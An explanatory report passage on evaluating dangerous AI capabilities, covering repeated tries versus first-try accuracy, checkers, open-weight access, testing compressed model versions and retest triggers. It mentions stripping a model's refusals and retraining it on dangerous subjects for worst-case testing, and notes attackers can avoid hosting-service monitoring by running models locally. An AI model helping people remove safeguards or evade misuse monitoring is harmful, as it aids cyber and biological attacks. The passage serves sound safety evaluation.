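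Over many tries, a model can produce a right answer to far more problems than common ways of choosing among its answers get right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems over many tries, but choosing its most common answer was right for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that several common ways of choosing an answer stopped improving before the number of tries reached 100.

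However, checkers may improve. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several unreliable checkers into a better one, then trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate it. That model kept 98.2% of the accuracy gain with a tiny fraction of the computation. A better checker could therefore make a small model more dangerous without any change to the model itself.

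### Quick and slow checks

In much cyber work, a computer can check the result. An attacker can test an exploit on a copy of the target program and see at once whether it works, so 49 failures use little more than computing time. The 50-try figure is then more relevant than the single-try figure. But NIST distinguishes this from attacking someone else's closely monitored system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A model has to be accurate on each try for that part of an attack.

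Laboratory work is usually much slower to check. Suppose the models in the example gave laboratory advice and each suggestion took a week to try. On average, the first success would take ten weeks with the small model and two with the large one. Trying 50 suggestions would take almost a year, and the $4.90 saved on each would be trivial compared with the cost of a week's work and materials. A beginner might also be unable to tell whether an experiment failed because of bad advice or poor technique.

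AISI found that extra computing seems to help most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, cyber security and mathematics. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within the budget evaluators usually allow. So evaluators should probably give most weight to results over many tries when testing cyber skills, and to how often the first answer is right when testing laboratory skills. Repeated tries can still matter in biology. Software can score some biological designs quickly, though a design that scores well may still fail in the laboratory. People also learn from their failures, so NIST recommends that laboratory trials last long enough for several attempts at each task.

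### Access as a separate factor

Evaluators should report access separately from capability scores, because access changes the risk without changing any test result.

Access matters more when an attack takes many tries. A hosting company might notice a customer making 50 failed attempts at the same exploit and close the account. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can fail without anyone else seeing, and can copy the model file to every suitable machine they own.

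Nobody can withdraw a model's parameters once they are published, so NIST suggests first offering the model through a hosted service to learn about its effects. It also recommends a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks.

Once the original model is public, anyone with the right hardware can quantize it, so withholding only the compressed version does little good. A developer should therefore test the likely compressed versions before publishing the original. The assessment should estimate how many more people could run a 4-bit copy than the original, and which dangerous abilities the copy keeps. This is an inference from NIST's advice to consider how a planned release changes the number of people with access.

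### When there are too many versions to test

People can make thousands of compressed versions of a popular model, and nobody can test them all. Evaluators already struggle to test far fewer models. Some told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had days instead of weeks to test a model before release. They also complained of rising computing costs and strict limits on how much they could use closed models. Evaluators can avoid those limits with open-weight models by running them on their own hardware, but people can also make many more versions of these models.

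Automated tests can be fairly cheap. In its cyber tests, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500, and testing a small model would probably cost less. Preparing good tasks can be far more expensive. One evaluator told Axios that information about a single unpublished vulnerability costs $50,000 to $100,000. But evaluators can reuse tasks for many models if they keep them private. Laboratory trials with people are harder to repeat, so the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models.

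For deliberate misuse, it is most efficient to test the strongest version of the model. Evaluators could take the least compressed copy, remove its refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject and give it good tools. If it still can't do the task, its quantized and pruned copies probably can't either. This method is inferred from how compression works. It doesn't cover a version that someone has trained on much better material, and if the strongest version can do the task, evaluators still have to find out which of the smaller ones can.

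Compression may also weaken a version's refusals or accuracy without ordinary users knowing. To check for this, evaluators could test a random sample of versions. If all 60 versions in a sample pass, evaluators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all versions would fail. With 2,000 versions, almost 100 could still fail. Sampling by number of downloads would protect more people but would do little against an attacker, who can look for a bad version or make one.

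Evaluators can also decide in advance what will trigger a new test. According to the Forum, many developers set a gain in performance or a period of time after which they will do a fuller assessment, even if the model seems far from dangerous. CSIS recommends that government agencies reassess the models they buy after material changes in performance. For compressed models, sensible triggers would include:

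- further training on cyber security or biology
- a gain larger than a preset margin on a test of one dangerous skill
- a new tool, checker or prompting method that clearly improves similar models
- a new compression method, or a large fall in refusals
- a fixed period, such as six months, since the last full test

The time limit is a common industry practice, though six months is only an example. The trigger for further training is an inference from GLM-5.3's gains after cyber training. Triggers work only if someone watches for them. The original developer can watch its own releases, but other people make many of the compressed versions. Hosting platforms can more easily notice new versions and count their downloads. NIST already recommends that these platforms monitor for evidence of misuse, and the platforms could also pass popular or specially trained versions on to evaluators.
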